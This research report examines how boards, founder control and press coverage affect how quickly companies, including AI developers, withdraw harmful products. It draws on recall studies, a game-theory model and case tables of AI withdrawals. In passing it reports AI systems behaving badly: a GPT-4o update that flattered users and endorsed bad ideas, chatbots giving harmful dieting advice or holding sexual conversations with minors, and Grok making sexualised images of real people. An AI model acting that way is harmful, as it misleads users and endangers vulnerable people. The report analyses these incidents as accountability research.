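Bad loans and weak drugs mostly cost a company its own money, but a delayed recall can injure customers, so recalls are a closer comparison to withdrawing a harmful AI product. The best-known study of boards and recall timing, *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (2021) by Wowak, Ball, Post and Ketchen, examined 4,271 medical product recalls by 92 publicly traded American companies between 2002 and 2013.

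For the most severe defects, companies with women on the board announced recalls 28 days (35%) sooner than companies with all-male boards. These figures imply that companies with women on the board took about 52 days to announce a recall after learning of a defect, compared with about 80 days for companies with all-male boards.

Companies with female directors made 120% more recalls for less severe defects, where companies had more discretion over whether to recall at all. Their boards may have been more cautious about minor defects, or the companies may have sold more products or had more defects to find. The result for severe defects is easier to interpret because it measures delay after a company knows there is a problem.

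Companies did not choose their directors at random, so a company that appoints women may also have better safety staff, or directors who are more willing to question executives. Most female directors are outsiders to the company, so a difference between boards with and without women may partly reflect independence. The study is good evidence that board composition is associated with recall timing, but weaker evidence that adding a woman to a board would speed up the company's next recall. It also does not establish whether directors with medical or engineering expertise would have a similar effect.

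*Does It Pay to Recall Your Product Early?* (Eilert et al., 2017) found that carmakers took longer to recall vehicles when the problem was more severe. A serious defect may take longer to investigate, and admitting it costs more. News coverage can add pressure to recall.

Directors also have to know about a defect before they can act on it. General Motors began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch in February 2014, about a decade after its engineers first received reports that the cars could stall. An investigation commissioned by the company found that the board had not heard about the switch until that month, so the board's composition could have made little difference to the delay.

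Boeing shareholders made a similar complaint after two crashes of the 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. In 2021 a Delaware court let their lawsuit proceed, partly because they plausibly alleged that the board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and no regular process for hearing about it. The directors settled, so the court never decided whether better reporting would have led them to ground the aircraft after the first crash.

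### What this predicts for founder-controlled AI developers

Some AI companies meet several of the conditions that these studies link to delay. Anthropic's founders, for example, have both approved releases and held the deciding vote among stockholders. If founders in this position approve a product that later proves harmful, they have a reason to defend the decision, and investors cannot easily replace them with someone who had no part in it. The change of course that followed turnover at the California banks might not happen until the founders chose to leave.

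A committee that cleared the launch may also be reluctant to reverse itself. In some experiments, small groups put more into failing projects, as individuals did, so sharing the decision among several directors may not prevent this. A director who joined after the launch would be better placed to recommend withdrawal, if the founders could not remove them for it.

The drug study suggests that companies would be slowest to drop their main product. Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, but the company dropped its Instagram image feature within three days, with little harm to the rest of its business. Anthropic would find it much harder to withdraw Claude. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra without changing its leadership, but that model was not yet on the market. The Meta and OpenAI cases therefore don't show how quickly founders would withdraw a successful product that their company depended on.

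Control could also make founders quicker to admit a mistake. They are unlikely to lose their jobs over it, and Simonson and Staw found that people were less inclined to persist with a failing course of action when a bad outcome was less threatening. Founders may also care about their company's reputation many years from now, while a hired chief executive may care more about the next few years. *Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found that chief executives paid more in stock options had more product recalls, but the link was weaker for founders. The study measured how often safety problems occurred, not how quickly companies responded to them.

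On balance, these studies suggest that a founder-controlled developer will be slower than others to withdraw an important product its founders approved, but not necessarily slower to cancel an unreleased model or a minor feature. This prediction is tentative because the laboratory evidence is inconsistent and none of the field studies compared founders who controlled their boards with founders who did not. It would be false if founders withdrew their main products as quickly as newly appointed chief executives withdrew equally harmful products they had inherited.

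## Does press coverage make companies change course?

Founders who control their boards have little reason to fear dismissal, but news coverage can still make them more likely to lose customers, employees and the goodwill of regulators. Research on carmakers, social media platforms and other companies suggests that some managers change course because of coverage. The size of the effect is much less certain, and none of this research measured it among AI developers.

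### How coverage could change a decision

Managers who expect customers, staff, investors or regulators to react to a story can compare the likely cost of that reaction with the cost of changing course. Suppose withdrawing a product would cost a company $5 million, and keeping it on sale risks losing a $40 million contract. If coverage raises the chance of losing the contract from 5% to 20%, the expected loss rises from $2 million to $8 million. Withdrawal is then cheaper, and the managers may choose it before the customer complains.

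Chief executives also have their own careers to consider. In *The Power of the Pen Reconsidered*, Liu, McConnell and Xu (2017) found that the amount and tone of press coverage large and mid-sized American companies received under their chief executives affected whether those executives sat on other companies' boards after they retired. Press coverage poses less career risk to a founder who never expects to work for anyone else.

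### Why coverage can seem more powerful than it is

Worse events attract more coverage, but they also give companies other reasons to act. Companies and their critics also give stories to the press. A company may brief reporters on a change it has already decided to make, which makes the decision seem to follow the story. This can happen without a briefing too. The Wall Street Journal's story about GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, came out after OpenAI had made its decision but before the company confirmed it.

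To get around both problems, researchers look for something that changes the amount of coverage without changing how serious the underlying problem is.

### Car recalls

Astvansh, Wang and Shi (2022), in *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm’s Voluntary Product Recalls*, studied 22 car brands in the United States from June 2009 to December 2020. For each brand and month, they searched a news database for reports that named the brand and contained words such as "defect" or "faulty". They then counted how many vehicles the brand recalled the following month per 1,000 it had sold over the previous year.

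Astvansh and colleagues counted 2,122 of the brands' 2,501 recalls in this period as voluntary, meaning that the company began the recall before the US road safety regulator had opened an investigation. They counted a recall that began after an investigation had opened as involuntary, even if the regulator never ordered it.

A quarter of the monthly observations had one safety report or none, and a quarter had nine or more. Going from one report to nine raised voluntary recalls in the next month by about 1.8 vehicles per 1,000 sold, or 75% of the average of 2.45.

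This estimate relies on coverage of environmental, social and governance problems at other brands from the same part of the world and the same end of the market. Trouble at one carmaker tends to bring its competitors more press attention too. Astvansh and colleagues assumed that a competitor's troubles affect a brand's recalls only through this attention. That may be wrong, because carmakers share suppliers. Many fitted Takata airbags, for example, and a dangerous airbag could bring one brand bad publicity and lead another to recall its own cars.

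The study also used two methods that do not need this assumption. The table shows their results, converted to the effect of eight more reports in a month.

| Type of recall | Method | Extra vehicles recalled per 1,000 sold | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Coverage of similar brands | 1.83 | Yes |
| Voluntary | Statistical correction based on the distribution of the news counts | 0.35 | Yes |
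| Voluntary | Reweighting to make brands with much and little coverage comparable | 0.31 | Yes |
| Involuntary | Coverage of similar brands | 0.44 | No |

All three methods found that more news led to more voluntary recalls, but the two alternatives gave an effect about a fifth as large as the main method's, or roughly 13% to 14% of the average. If worse defects were inflating the link between news and recalls, a method that removed this bias should have given a smaller estimate than simple reweighting. The main method's estimate was almost six times as large, so the smaller estimates are a safer guide.

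Astvansh and colleagues found that news coverage had no significant effect on involuntary recalls. This fits their explanation that coverage works by changing managers' minds, since managers have less choice once the regulator has stepped in. If dangerous defects were instead producing both the coverage and the recalls, coverage should also predict involuntary recalls, because dangerous defects cause those too.

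The check has two weaknesses. There were only 379 involuntary recalls, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect three-quarters as large as the main one for voluntary recalls. Investigations can also last many months, so a one-month-ahead test could miss news that prompted the regulator to act.

The tone of coverage mattered as well as its volume. When reports were strongly negative, an increase from one report to nine raised voluntary recalls by 76% of their average, but when reports were barely negative, additional reports had no clear effect. Positive reports did not significantly weaken the effect of coverage in the main analysis. Only articles mainly about defects and recalls clearly predicted more recalls, while those focused on profits and sales may have predicted fewer.

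Some of those articles probably covered recalls already under way. If a company recalled one model in March and extended the recall to another in April, as it had already planned, the March coverage would seem to have caused the April recall.

Astvansh and colleagues also report that coverage increased voluntary recalls only for severe defects, such as those that could cause a crash or a fire. The figures in their accepted manuscript don't quite support this. In regressions like theirs, the coefficients for severe and minor voluntary recalls should add up to the coefficient for all voluntary recalls, which is 0.229. They add up to 0.284, which is exactly the total for voluntary and involuntary recalls, and the other coefficients match in the same way. The comparison seems to have included involuntary recalls by mistake. It still suggests that coverage matters more for severe defects, but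 it doesn't show that the effect is limited to voluntary recalls of those defects.

### Rules on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube

Software companies can respond to criticism more cheaply than carmakers, by rewriting their rules. Researchers collected 19,560 articles about Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 26 American and British news outlets, published between 2005 and 2021. A language model trained on hand-labelled examples classified about a third of the articles as negative. The researchers compared this coverage with 252 substantial changes to the platforms' terms of service, privacy policies and community guidelines from 2007 onwards.

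The researchers expected platforms to respond to sustained criticism rather than to a single article, so they added up the negative coverage each platform had received since its last policy change. Their model estimated the rate at which platforms changed policy again, given the time since the last change (the hazard rate). It allowed platforms a week to react and accounted for other coverage, reports of regulatory action and recent changes by competitors.

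Each additional unit of negative coverage multiplied the hazard rate by 1.06, so ten units would multiply it by 1.06<sup>10</sup>, or about 1.8. The effect was strongest in the first three months after a policy change and had disappeared by about 32 weeks. Policy changes did not predict negative coverage over the following four weeks, which makes it less likely that the changes were causing the criticism.

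In the same model, however, each unit of reported regulatory action multiplied the hazard rate by 0.87, as if the threat of regulation made platforms less likely to change their rules. A more plausible explanation is that the different kinds of coverage rose and fell together, so the model could not cleanly separate their effects. That is also a reason to be cautious about the figure for negative coverage, and the researchers did not claim to have shown cause and effect.

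The researchers counted changes but did not examine their content, so a platform might have loosened a rule or changed one unrelated to the criticism. Criticism of a platform's policies predicted changes no better than negative coverage in general, which would be surprising if companies were mostly fixing the particular faults journalists had found.

The policy documents also cannot show whether a company enforced its rules. A platform can ban a type of post and leave most examples online. New rules do not always last, either. In October 2020 Facebook promised to stop running political advertisements after the polls closed in the US election, and it lifted the ban the following March. An AI developer could similarly respond to bad publicity by rewriting its usage policy without changing how its model behaves.

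### Abandoned acquisitions

Dropping a planned acquisition is harder to fake than rewriting a policy. *The Role of the Media in Corporate Governance* (Liu and McConnell, 2013) examines 636 large acquisition attempts between 1990 and 2010 in which the buyer's share price fell when the deal was announced. A bigger fall is a stronger sign that investors think the deal is a mistake. Managers responded more to this sign, and so were more likely to drop a bad deal, when press coverage of the deal was heavier and more negative.

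This is better evidence than a simple link between criticism and cancellation, because it compares how managers responded to similar stock market reactions. But journalists may have found faults that the share price did not reflect, and managers may have dropped the deal because of those faults.

Online criticism may have a similar effect. *Are Managers Listening to Twitter?* found that companies were more likely to withdraw from an acquisition after negative tweets about it, even after accounting for share prices and traditional news. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* describes similar results for small investors' message-board posts, based on 303 acquisition attempts that reduced the buyer's value. Among carmakers, however, Astvansh and colleagues' main analysis found that brands with more user posts about safety made fewer voluntary recalls. Investors' posts may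 give managers useful information about a deal, whereas a carmaker's engineers probably know more about a defect than most drivers do.

The effect of the press also seems to depend on what a society expects of its companies. Kim's *Cross-Country Variation in the Effectiveness of the Media's Corporate Governance Role* found that coverage did more to stop bad acquisitions in countries where people trusted one another more or cared more about shareholders' wealth. Press freedom made no direct difference.

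### Russian companies and an activist fund

*The Corporate Governance Role of the Media* (Zingales, 2008) summarises a study by Alexander Dyck, Natalya Volchkova and Luigi Zingales. The study covered companies that violated good corporate governance between 1999 and 2002, often at the expense of their smaller shareholders. An investment fund in Russia gave the researchers a way to separate the effect of press coverage from the seriousness of the offence.

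The Hermitage Fund, which invested in Russian companies, took violations at those companies to the press. Their violations were therefore likely to get more coverage than equally serious ones elsewhere. Researchers used this difference to estimate that each additional article in the Financial Times or The Wall Street Journal raised the chance that a company would reverse a violation by five percentage points.

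Hermitage could also pressure companies in other ways, such as complaining to officials or going to court. If it did so more often where it was also seeking publicity, those efforts caused some of the five-percentage-point effect. The estimate also comes from a few unusual years in Russia, and from companies that wanted money from abroad or at least had foreign shareholders.

In the study, press coverage made companies change course only when they had violated a widely accepted norm. Most people already object to a company using their photographs without asking, so a reporter who reveals it does not have to explain why it is wrong. But few people have a settled view on how closely an AI developer should be able to monitor its models' written reasoning. Even accurate reporting on that subject may put little pressure on a company until more of the public has decided what to expect.

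### Publicised fines and closed newspapers

Coverage of one company can also change how others behave. In 2009 the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) began issuing press releases about employers with large fines. According to Safety+Health's *‘Regulation by Shaming’*, the threshold was $40,000, and OSHA sent the releases to local media and trade publications.

In *Regulation by Shaming*, Johnson (2020) used OSHA's threshold for publicising fines to measure the effect of publicity. An employer fined $41,000 has probably broken the rules about as badly as one fined $39,000, but OSHA would publicise only the larger fine. If nearby employers later behave differently in the two cases, publicity is the likely reason.

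After OSHA issued a press release about safety violations at one workplace, other workplaces complied substantially better and had fewer injuries. OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one release did. Johnson's evidence suggests that employers feared a costly reaction from their workers. According to the American Economic Association's summary of the research, publicity might have less effect now that unions and local newspapers are weaker.

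Of these studies, Johnson's best handles the problem that worse events attract more coverage. But it measured the effect of press releases, not of reporters' own investigations. OSHA had also already inspected and fined these workplaces, so the publicity strengthened a working system of regulation rather than replacing one. Employers who read about a fine may have worried about the fine as well as the bad publicity.

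Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter (2022) found in *When the Local Newspaper Leaves Town* that after a local newspaper closed, nearby facilities owned by listed companies committed 1.1% more recorded violations and their penalties rose by 15%. The severity of a factory's violations is unlikely to explain this pattern, because a newspaper rarely closes because of one factory's conduct. A declining local economy could both close a newspaper and lead companies to cut corners, but the researchers concluded that economic conditions did not account for their results.

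Misconduct may have increased by more than these figures show, because regulators sometimes learn of violations from the press. Johnson's results and those on newspaper closures both indicate that coverage can deter harmful conduct. An AI developer might likewise drop a risky feature after seeing the press criticize a competitor, and nobody would record this as a withdrawal.

### A model of the press as a "soft regulator" of AI

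In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) asked whether reporting alone could make AI developers choose safety. One of their motivating examples was an investigation by the news site Vox into clauses in OpenAI's contracts that had stopped departing employees from criticising the company. OpenAI removed the clauses after the story.

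One mathematical model of this question has two groups of players, developers and users. Developers choose to make safe or unsafe products, and safety costs them extra. Users can adopt every product, refuse every product or follow one of two news sources. The reliable source judges products correctly 90% of the time, but users pay for it. The unreliable one is free and no more accurate than a coin toss. Over time, players copy strategies that have worked well for others in their group.

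In the standard version, a developer gains 0.4 when a user adopts its product and pays 0.1 to make the product safe. A user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one and pays 0.1 for reliable news. These numbers give the following average payoffs:

| User's strategy | User, if product is safe | User, if product is unsafe | Developer, if product is safe | Developer, if product is unsafe |
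|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 0 | −0.10 | 0 |
| Adopt everything | 0.40 | −0.80 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Follow unreliable news | 0.20 | −0.40 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Follow reliable news | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.26 | 0.04 |

Only users who follow reliable news make safety worth paying for. Everyone else treats safe and unsafe products alike, so a developer loses 0.1 by making its product safe. Let *s* be the share of users who follow reliable news, *q* its accuracy, *b* the developer's gain from adoption and *c* the cost of safety. Safe development pays better if

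*s*(2*q* − 1)*b* > *c*.

With the standard values, more than 31% of users must follow reliable news (0.32*s* > 0.1). Even if every user followed it, the news would have to be right more than 62.5% of the time. When safety costs more, the news must be more accurate or have more followers. In the simulations, cooperation broke down once safety cost more than about 0.25.

Users also need a reason to pay for news. They do better by adopting every product when almost all are safe, and by refusing every product when almost all are unsafe. With the standard parameter values, paying for reliable news is their best choice only when between about 41% and 82% of developers make safe products. If the news cost users more than about 0.21, paying for it would never be their best choice.

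When reliable news makes developers safer, users stop paying for it and adopt every product, which lets unsafe developers take advantage of them. As more users suffer harm, reliable news becomes worth paying for again and the cycle can restart. But in 38.6% of the more than one million combinations of starting strategies the researchers tried, every developer ended up making unsafe products and every user refused them. In a second version, with a limited number of players who occasionally tried new strategies at random, the population could escape from this state.

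The researchers chose the model's payoffs and did not estimate them from any company's decisions, so the model is not evidence about how companies behave. It is useful for showing what would have to be true for press scrutiny to work without regulation, and some of those conditions are demanding. For instance, users must be able to refuse the product and must be the people it harms. Meta's Instagram feature could use the public photographs of people who did not use the feature themselves, so refusing to use it would not have protected them.

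The model also treats reporters as unbiased and equally well informed about every developer. In practice, they can test a public chatbot themselves but usually depend on leaks or company statements for information about a system that a developer runs only internally. If their reports on such systems are no better than guesses, *q* is 0.5 and the left side of the inequality is zero, so coverage gives the developer no reason to pay for safety, however many people read it.

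## How often, and how fast, are AI products withdrawn after criticism?

Companies have removed some AI products within a day of the first complaints and kept others available for more than a year. It is much less clear how often criticism leads to a withdrawal, because the two main studies both started from systems that had already attracted attention, and neither followed a fixed group of criticised products over time.

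### What the two studies counted

Chappidi and Singh searched the AIAAIC repository, a crowdsourced list of 2,109 entries, and found 91 abandoned systems (4.3%). *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) examined 40 contested algorithms, of which 24 (60%) had been abandoned.

The gap comes largely from how Johnson and colleagues chose their cases. They wanted well-documented disputes from many fields, and stopped adding cases when new ones revealed no new patterns. They also counted an algorithm as abandoned if at least one organisation had dropped it, so their 60% doesn't estimate how often campaigns succeed.

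The 4.3% figure is probably too low. Chappidi and Singh searched only the column describing how an organisation responded, so they would have missed withdrawals that contributors did not record there. They also left out systems that later came back. And some entries concern scams or the contents of datasets, where there was no AI product to withdraw.

The researchers then counted the cases involving each of their six overlapping causes. Their text and summary table give slightly different counts for the repository, so figures that appear only in the table are in brackets below. The survey column covers 12 systems that practitioners' organisations had abandoned and five that respondents thought should have been abandoned.

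| Factor | Repository cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | 48 (45) | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 38 (37) | 1 |
| Technical difficulties in development | 26 (23) | 14 |
| Shortage of resources | 4 | 9 |
| Organisational dynamics | 3 (10) | 9 |

Stakeholder feedback contributed to about half the cases in both columns. In the repository, it often meant a backlash on social media, criticism from advocacy groups or an investigation by journalists. Practitioners in the survey instead described advice gathered through consultation, reluctant users and, in one case, the expected disapproval of other academics.

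Only 28 practitioners, recruited through professional networks, gave usable answers to the survey, but it covers decisions that the public rarely hears about. In five of the 12 abandoned projects, respondents cited too little support from leaders, and most described no formal process for deciding whether to go ahead.

The five systems that went ahead against a respondent's judgement were tools for summarising political news, predicting software bugs, managing security weaknesses, extracting details from leases and detecting disease outbreaks. These respondents mostly cited technical problems or a lack of resources, and none cited ethical or legal concerns. The one who worked on the lease tool had warned that it might invent information, but the client wanted an AI product. Objections like these are unlikely to reach an incident repository unless the system later causes visible harm.

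### Why public cases exaggerate the role of publicity

Suppose companies withdraw 100 products, 20 because of a public outcry and 80 for private reasons such as cost. A repository built from press reports might record 18 of the 20 but only 8 of the 80. Public outcry would then appear to explain 18 of the 26 recorded withdrawals, or 69%, although it caused only 20% of all withdrawals.

Press reports also reveal some causes better than others. Journalists can see that users complained, but usually can't see that a director objected or a budget ran out. The low count for organisational dynamics is therefore weak evidence that boards and executives seldom matter. Stanford University took its language model Alpaca offline in 2023 after critics worried about misinformation, but according to Chappidi and Singh, the university's spokesperson cited only the cost of maintaining it.

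Even a complete list of withdrawals could not show how much criticism matters, because it would omit the criticised products that were not withdrawn. Johnson and colleagues included 16 of these, so their study is more useful for asking why some campaigns fail.

### From discovery to withdrawal

Johnson and colleagues divide a campaign against an algorithm into six phases, which can overlap or repeat. Critics discover the system or its harm, gather evidence, and spread their concerns. The owner responds and decides whether to repair or abandon the system. After abandoning it, the owner may still have to deal with people the system harmed.

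The US National Eating Disorders Association announced that it would shut down its chatbot, Tessa, two days after an activist posted screenshots of it giving dieting advice that could trigger an eating disorder. The charity had released Tessa in February 2022. In May 2023, five days before the screenshots appeared, the broadcaster NPR reported that the charity had dismissed its helpline staff after they unionised and would direct people to Tessa. A vice-president of the charity accused the activist of lying, then retracted the accusation.

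For 20 months, the public did not know that Pittsburgh was testing software to predict where crimes would happen. Researchers revealed the pilot in a paper in October 2018. The city said it had ended the programme in June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, when a petition against the programme gathered about 3,600 signatures. The council banned such software that September.

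In 2019, Jordan's government began using an algorithm, in a programme called Takaful, to decide which poor families received cash. After complaints, officials stopped using the algorithm to set payment amounts but still used it to decide eligibility. Human Rights Watch published a critical investigation in June 2023, and large news outlets covered it, but the system was still in use when Johnson and colleagues wrote their study.

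Press coverage sometimes worked by alerting someone with more power. Oregon had spent four years testing a tool to predict child maltreatment when the Associated Press published a critical story. A US senator then contacted the state's human services department, and about two weeks after the story, the department decided to drop the tool.

Owners ended most of the abandoned systems by choice, not under a legal order. Cases that courts or regulators decided took much longer, often years. Lawyers for disabled people in Idaho spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to win a settlement over an algorithm that had cut home-care budgets. A legal order can also be mistaken for the cause of an earlier withdrawal. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid stopped using facial recognition in 2020, after a Reuters investigation, and in 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) banned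 it from using the technology for five years.

Johnson and colleagues found that consumer products were withdrawn faster than systems that organisations used on people who might not know about them. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were also easier to withdraw than algorithms built into a bureaucracy. These are qualitative comparisons of selected cases, but they fit what happened to the best-known consumer products.

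### Eleven withdrawals and restrictions

The response times below run from the first prominent complaint or press report to the day the company made or announced its main change. The start date is sometimes uncertain by a day or so. A legal step means a lawsuit, an official investigation or a public inquiry by a regulator.

| Product | Launch | Withdrawal or restriction | Days from launch | Days from criticism | Days from first legal step |
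|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Earth's AI image tool | 30 July 2026 | 31 July 2026 | 1 | Under 1 | None known |
| Galactica, Meta's science model | 15 November 2022 | 17 November 2022 | 2 | About 1 | None known |
| Gemini's images of people | 1 February 2024 | 22 February 2024 | 21 | About 1 | None known |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | 25 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 3 | About 2 | None known |
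| Instagram's AI image feature | 7 July 2026 | 10 July 2026 | 3 | 2 to 3 | None known |
| Tessa | February 2022 | May 2023 | About 460 | 2 | None known |
| Grok's sexualised images | Late December 2025 | 14 January 2026 | About 21 | About 12 | About 12 |
| Microsoft Recall | Announced 20 May 2024 | 13 June 2024 | 24, from announcement | About 23 | About 22 |
| Apple's AI news summaries | 28 October 2024 | 16 January 2025 | 80 | 34 | None known |
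| Meta's AI characters, for teenagers | July 2024 | 23 January 2026 | About 540 | About 270 | About 160 |
| Character.AI's open-ended chat, for minors | September 2022 | 29 October 2025 | About 1,140 | 371 | 372 |

In seven of the 11 cases, the company acted within two weeks of the first prominent criticism. This does not measure how fast companies typically respond, because the table includes only products that were eventually withdrawn or restricted. The table also excludes models that developers delayed before announcing a release. It includes Recall because Microsoft had announced it and outsiders had tested it.

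The fastest withdrawals are the best evidence that criticism changes decisions, since little else could have happened between release and withdrawal. Google added its image generator to Google Earth on a Thursday and removed it within a day. By Friday, people had posted fake pictures of bomb craters in Gaza and damage at Iranian nuclear sites, according to Herald Business' *Google Earth pulls AI image-editing feature within a day over misinformation fears*. The product manager said some of the images appeared to violate Google's policies. The Straits Times' *‘Irresponsible’: Google rolls back new satellite image AI tool after backlash* (2026) also attributed the reversal to objections from researchers and other organisations.

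Google had anticipated some misuse, so it watermarked the images and kept them off the map that other users saw. Critics persuaded the company that these safeguards were not enough, or at least that the feature was not worth defending.

Meta was even more direct about why it removed the Instagram feature, saying it had heard the feedback that the feature "missed the mark". *Meta Removes Muse AI Instagram Feature After Backlash* (Lindsay, 2026) also linked the decision to days of public protest. Privacy groups had joined the users, talent agency and actors' union in objecting, but none of them could order Meta to act.

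OpenAI's closure of its Sora video app in March 2026 is harder to explain. The app had raised copyright concerns when it came out the previous September, but OpenAI had since reached deals with some studios, Khaleej Times noted. The table omits the closure because there is too little public evidence that criticism led to it.

### What separates fast cases from slow ones

The companies lost little from the quickest withdrawals. Google Earth, Instagram and Gemini kept running without the features that caused trouble. When users complained that an update had made GPT-4o flatter them and endorse bad ideas, OpenAI restored the previous version. Some of its expert testers had already found the new model's behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI released it because other tests and users' ratings looked good.

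Character.AI had more to lose, because conversations with AI characters were its main product. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old, killed himself after forming an attachment to one of these characters, and his mother sued the company in October 2024. The company added protections for teenagers but took another year to announce that it would end open-ended chat for minors. It said under-18s made up less than 10% of its users, so it was not giving up most of its business.

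An algorithm cannot always simply be switched off, because something may have to replace it. When courts ruled against algorithms that assessed people for home care, officials had to find another way to allocate care, for example by training human assessors. By contrast, British exam boards replaced grades set by an algorithm within about a week in August 2020, after students protested, because they already had teachers' estimates to use instead.

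Companies also acted faster when outsiders could easily reproduce the fault. Anyone could ask Gemini for a picture of a German soldier from the 1940s and post the inaccurate result, or share a screenshot of GPT-4o praising a foolish plan. Character.AI's conversations were private, and some parents learned what their children had been reading only after the children had come to harm.

Companies did not reliably act sooner when there were identifiable victims. Google removed its satellite image tool without anyone having been hurt. Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, altered photographs of real women and children to show them in little or no clothing, and Khaleej Times put the number of such images in the millions. On 9 January X, the social network that hosts Grok, first limited some image generation to paying subscribers. The British government objected that this turned an unlawful capability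 into a premium service. Five days later X said it would stop all users from editing pictures of real people in this way.

X faced official pressure almost as soon as it faced widespread press coverage. India demanded action on 2 January, and Britain's communications regulator opened a formal investigation on 12 January, two days before the broader restriction. This makes it impossible to separate the effect of the outcry from that of the law.

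Companies in the table that faced legal action took longer to withdraw their products, but this does not show that legal action slowed them down. The longer a product stays on sale, the more time there is for lawsuits, and a product withdrawn after three days leaves no time for one. Companies may also resist longer when withdrawing could look like an admission of fault.

Meta faced growing press coverage and legal pressure at the same time. The Wall Street Journal reported in April 2025 that Meta's chatbots would engage in sexual conversations with users who said they were minors. In August, Reuters revealed internal rules that had allowed romantic conversations with children. Two weeks later, Meta said it would retrain its chatbots and restrict which characters teenagers could use. Texas had opened an investigation by then, and the FTC demanded information in September. In January 2026,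 shortly before a trial in New Mexico over children's safety on its platforms, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters. It presented the change as a pause while it built a version with more parental controls.

Several of the slower companies tried smaller changes before withdrawing a product. Apple's AI summaries falsely told some iPhone users that the BBC was reporting that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering an insurance executive, had shot himself. Apple promised clearer labels, then ten days later turned off the summaries for news apps. Microsoft said it would make Recall, a tool that took regular screenshots of a user's activity, optional, and postponed it six days later. These companies began with the easiest response, as did the social media platforms that changed their written rules after bad press.

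### Which products came back

Many withdrawals were temporary. Google restored Gemini's ability to create images of people in August 2024, at first for paying users, and barred realistic images of identifiable individuals. Microsoft gave Recall to volunteer testers that November and released it more widely in April 2025. This version was off by default and encrypted its records. Apple brought back news summaries in September 2025, but users had to opt in and saw a warning that the summaries might be wrong.

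Whether these cases count as withdrawals depends on the rule used. Gemini's images of people were unavailable for 188 days, just over six months. Recall was unavailable to testers for 162 days and to the general public for 316. The Google Earth tool and Instagram's feature will not reach the six-month mark until January 2027, so they cannot be classified yet. Chappidi and Singh's stricter rule would exclude Gemini's images, Recall and Apple's summaries, which are among the most prominent reversals, because all three returned.

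Developers kept other products available in a narrower form. Meta removed Galactica's public demo but left the model available to researchers. Character.AI replaced open-ended chat for minors with interactive stories. OpenAI withdrew only one version of GPT-4o. It later retired the model, but had to bring it back because users wanted to keep it.

Meta's Instagram decision was also narrower than some headlines suggested. The underlying image generator stayed on WhatsApp and in the Meta AI app. Singh notes in *What was Meta's Muse AI, the feature pulled days after its launch?* that the removal did not stop Meta from using public Instagram posts for other AI purposes. People who had objected to that broader use got only part of what they wanted.

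A system can also be dropped in one place and remain in use elsewhere. PredPol sold software that predicted where crimes would occur. Los Angeles police stopped using it, but dozens of other American cities still had contracts. A month later, the company renamed itself Geolitica. SoundThinking, another police technology company, acquired some of its intellectual property in 2023, according to Johnson and colleagues.

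### Facial recognition

Four large companies faced similar criticism over facial recognition at about the same time, so their responses can be compared over a longer period. Wen and Holweg (2023) did this for 2010 to 2020 in *A phenomenological perspective on AI ethical failures*, using 166 media reports and 48 company documents.

Amazon was the most defensive. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) revealed that it was marketing its Rekognition software to police. A petition against these sales gathered 150,000 signatures, and some employees protested. In July the ACLU reported that Rekognition had wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to mugshots. Amazon blamed misuse by customers and said researchers had tested the software incorrectly.

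Amazon's board took the same side in 2019, recommending a vote against a shareholder proposal to prohibit sales of the technology to governments. The proposal failed. Amazon did not stop police use until June 2020, about two weeks after George Floyd's death.

| Company | Main response before June 2020 | Decision in June 2020 | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Blamed misuse by others | Paused police use for one year | Extended the pause indefinitely in 2021 |
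| IBM | Improved its data and software | Stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition | Agreed to build a UK system with face matching, reported in 2023 |
| Microsoft | Called for regulation and hired an outside auditor | Said it would not sell to US police until a federal law existed | Barred US police from using its Azure OpenAI service for facial recognition in 2024 |
| Google | Declined from 2018 to sell a general-purpose tool | Repeated its existing policy | Dropped its pledge against certain surveillance technology in 2025 |

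Wen and Holweg suggest that companies resist criticism more when a technology matters to their revenue or strategy. Amazon fits this pattern poorly by their own figures, since Rekognition brought in about $3 million of its $25.7 billion in cloud revenue in 2018, or roughly 0.01%. Amazon may have been defending future government contracts, but Rekognition was not a major source of income. Google gave up even less, because it mostly sold software that detected faces without identifying them.

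Fear of investors does not explain the decisions well either. Wen and Holweg compared share prices and the tone of news coverage for four weeks before and after the first critical reports, and found only short-lived changes. IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced their restrictions within four days in June 2020. The protests after Floyd's death probably mattered more than the earlier campaigns, although those campaigns had given the companies a specific demand to meet. After IBM acted, its competitors may also have worried about being the last to follow.

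### Audits that named companies

In early 2018, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published *Gender Shades*, a test of software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. All three programs made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men.

Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies later that year, along with Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). They found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points at the original three companies. It was 31.4% at Amazon and 22.5% at Kairos.

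This is suggestive evidence that naming companies makes them improve, but there was no earlier measurement of Amazon and Kairos, so they might have been improving too, from a worse starting point. IBM said when the first audit came out that it had already been working on a better model for eight or nine months, so some of its improvement had begun before publication.

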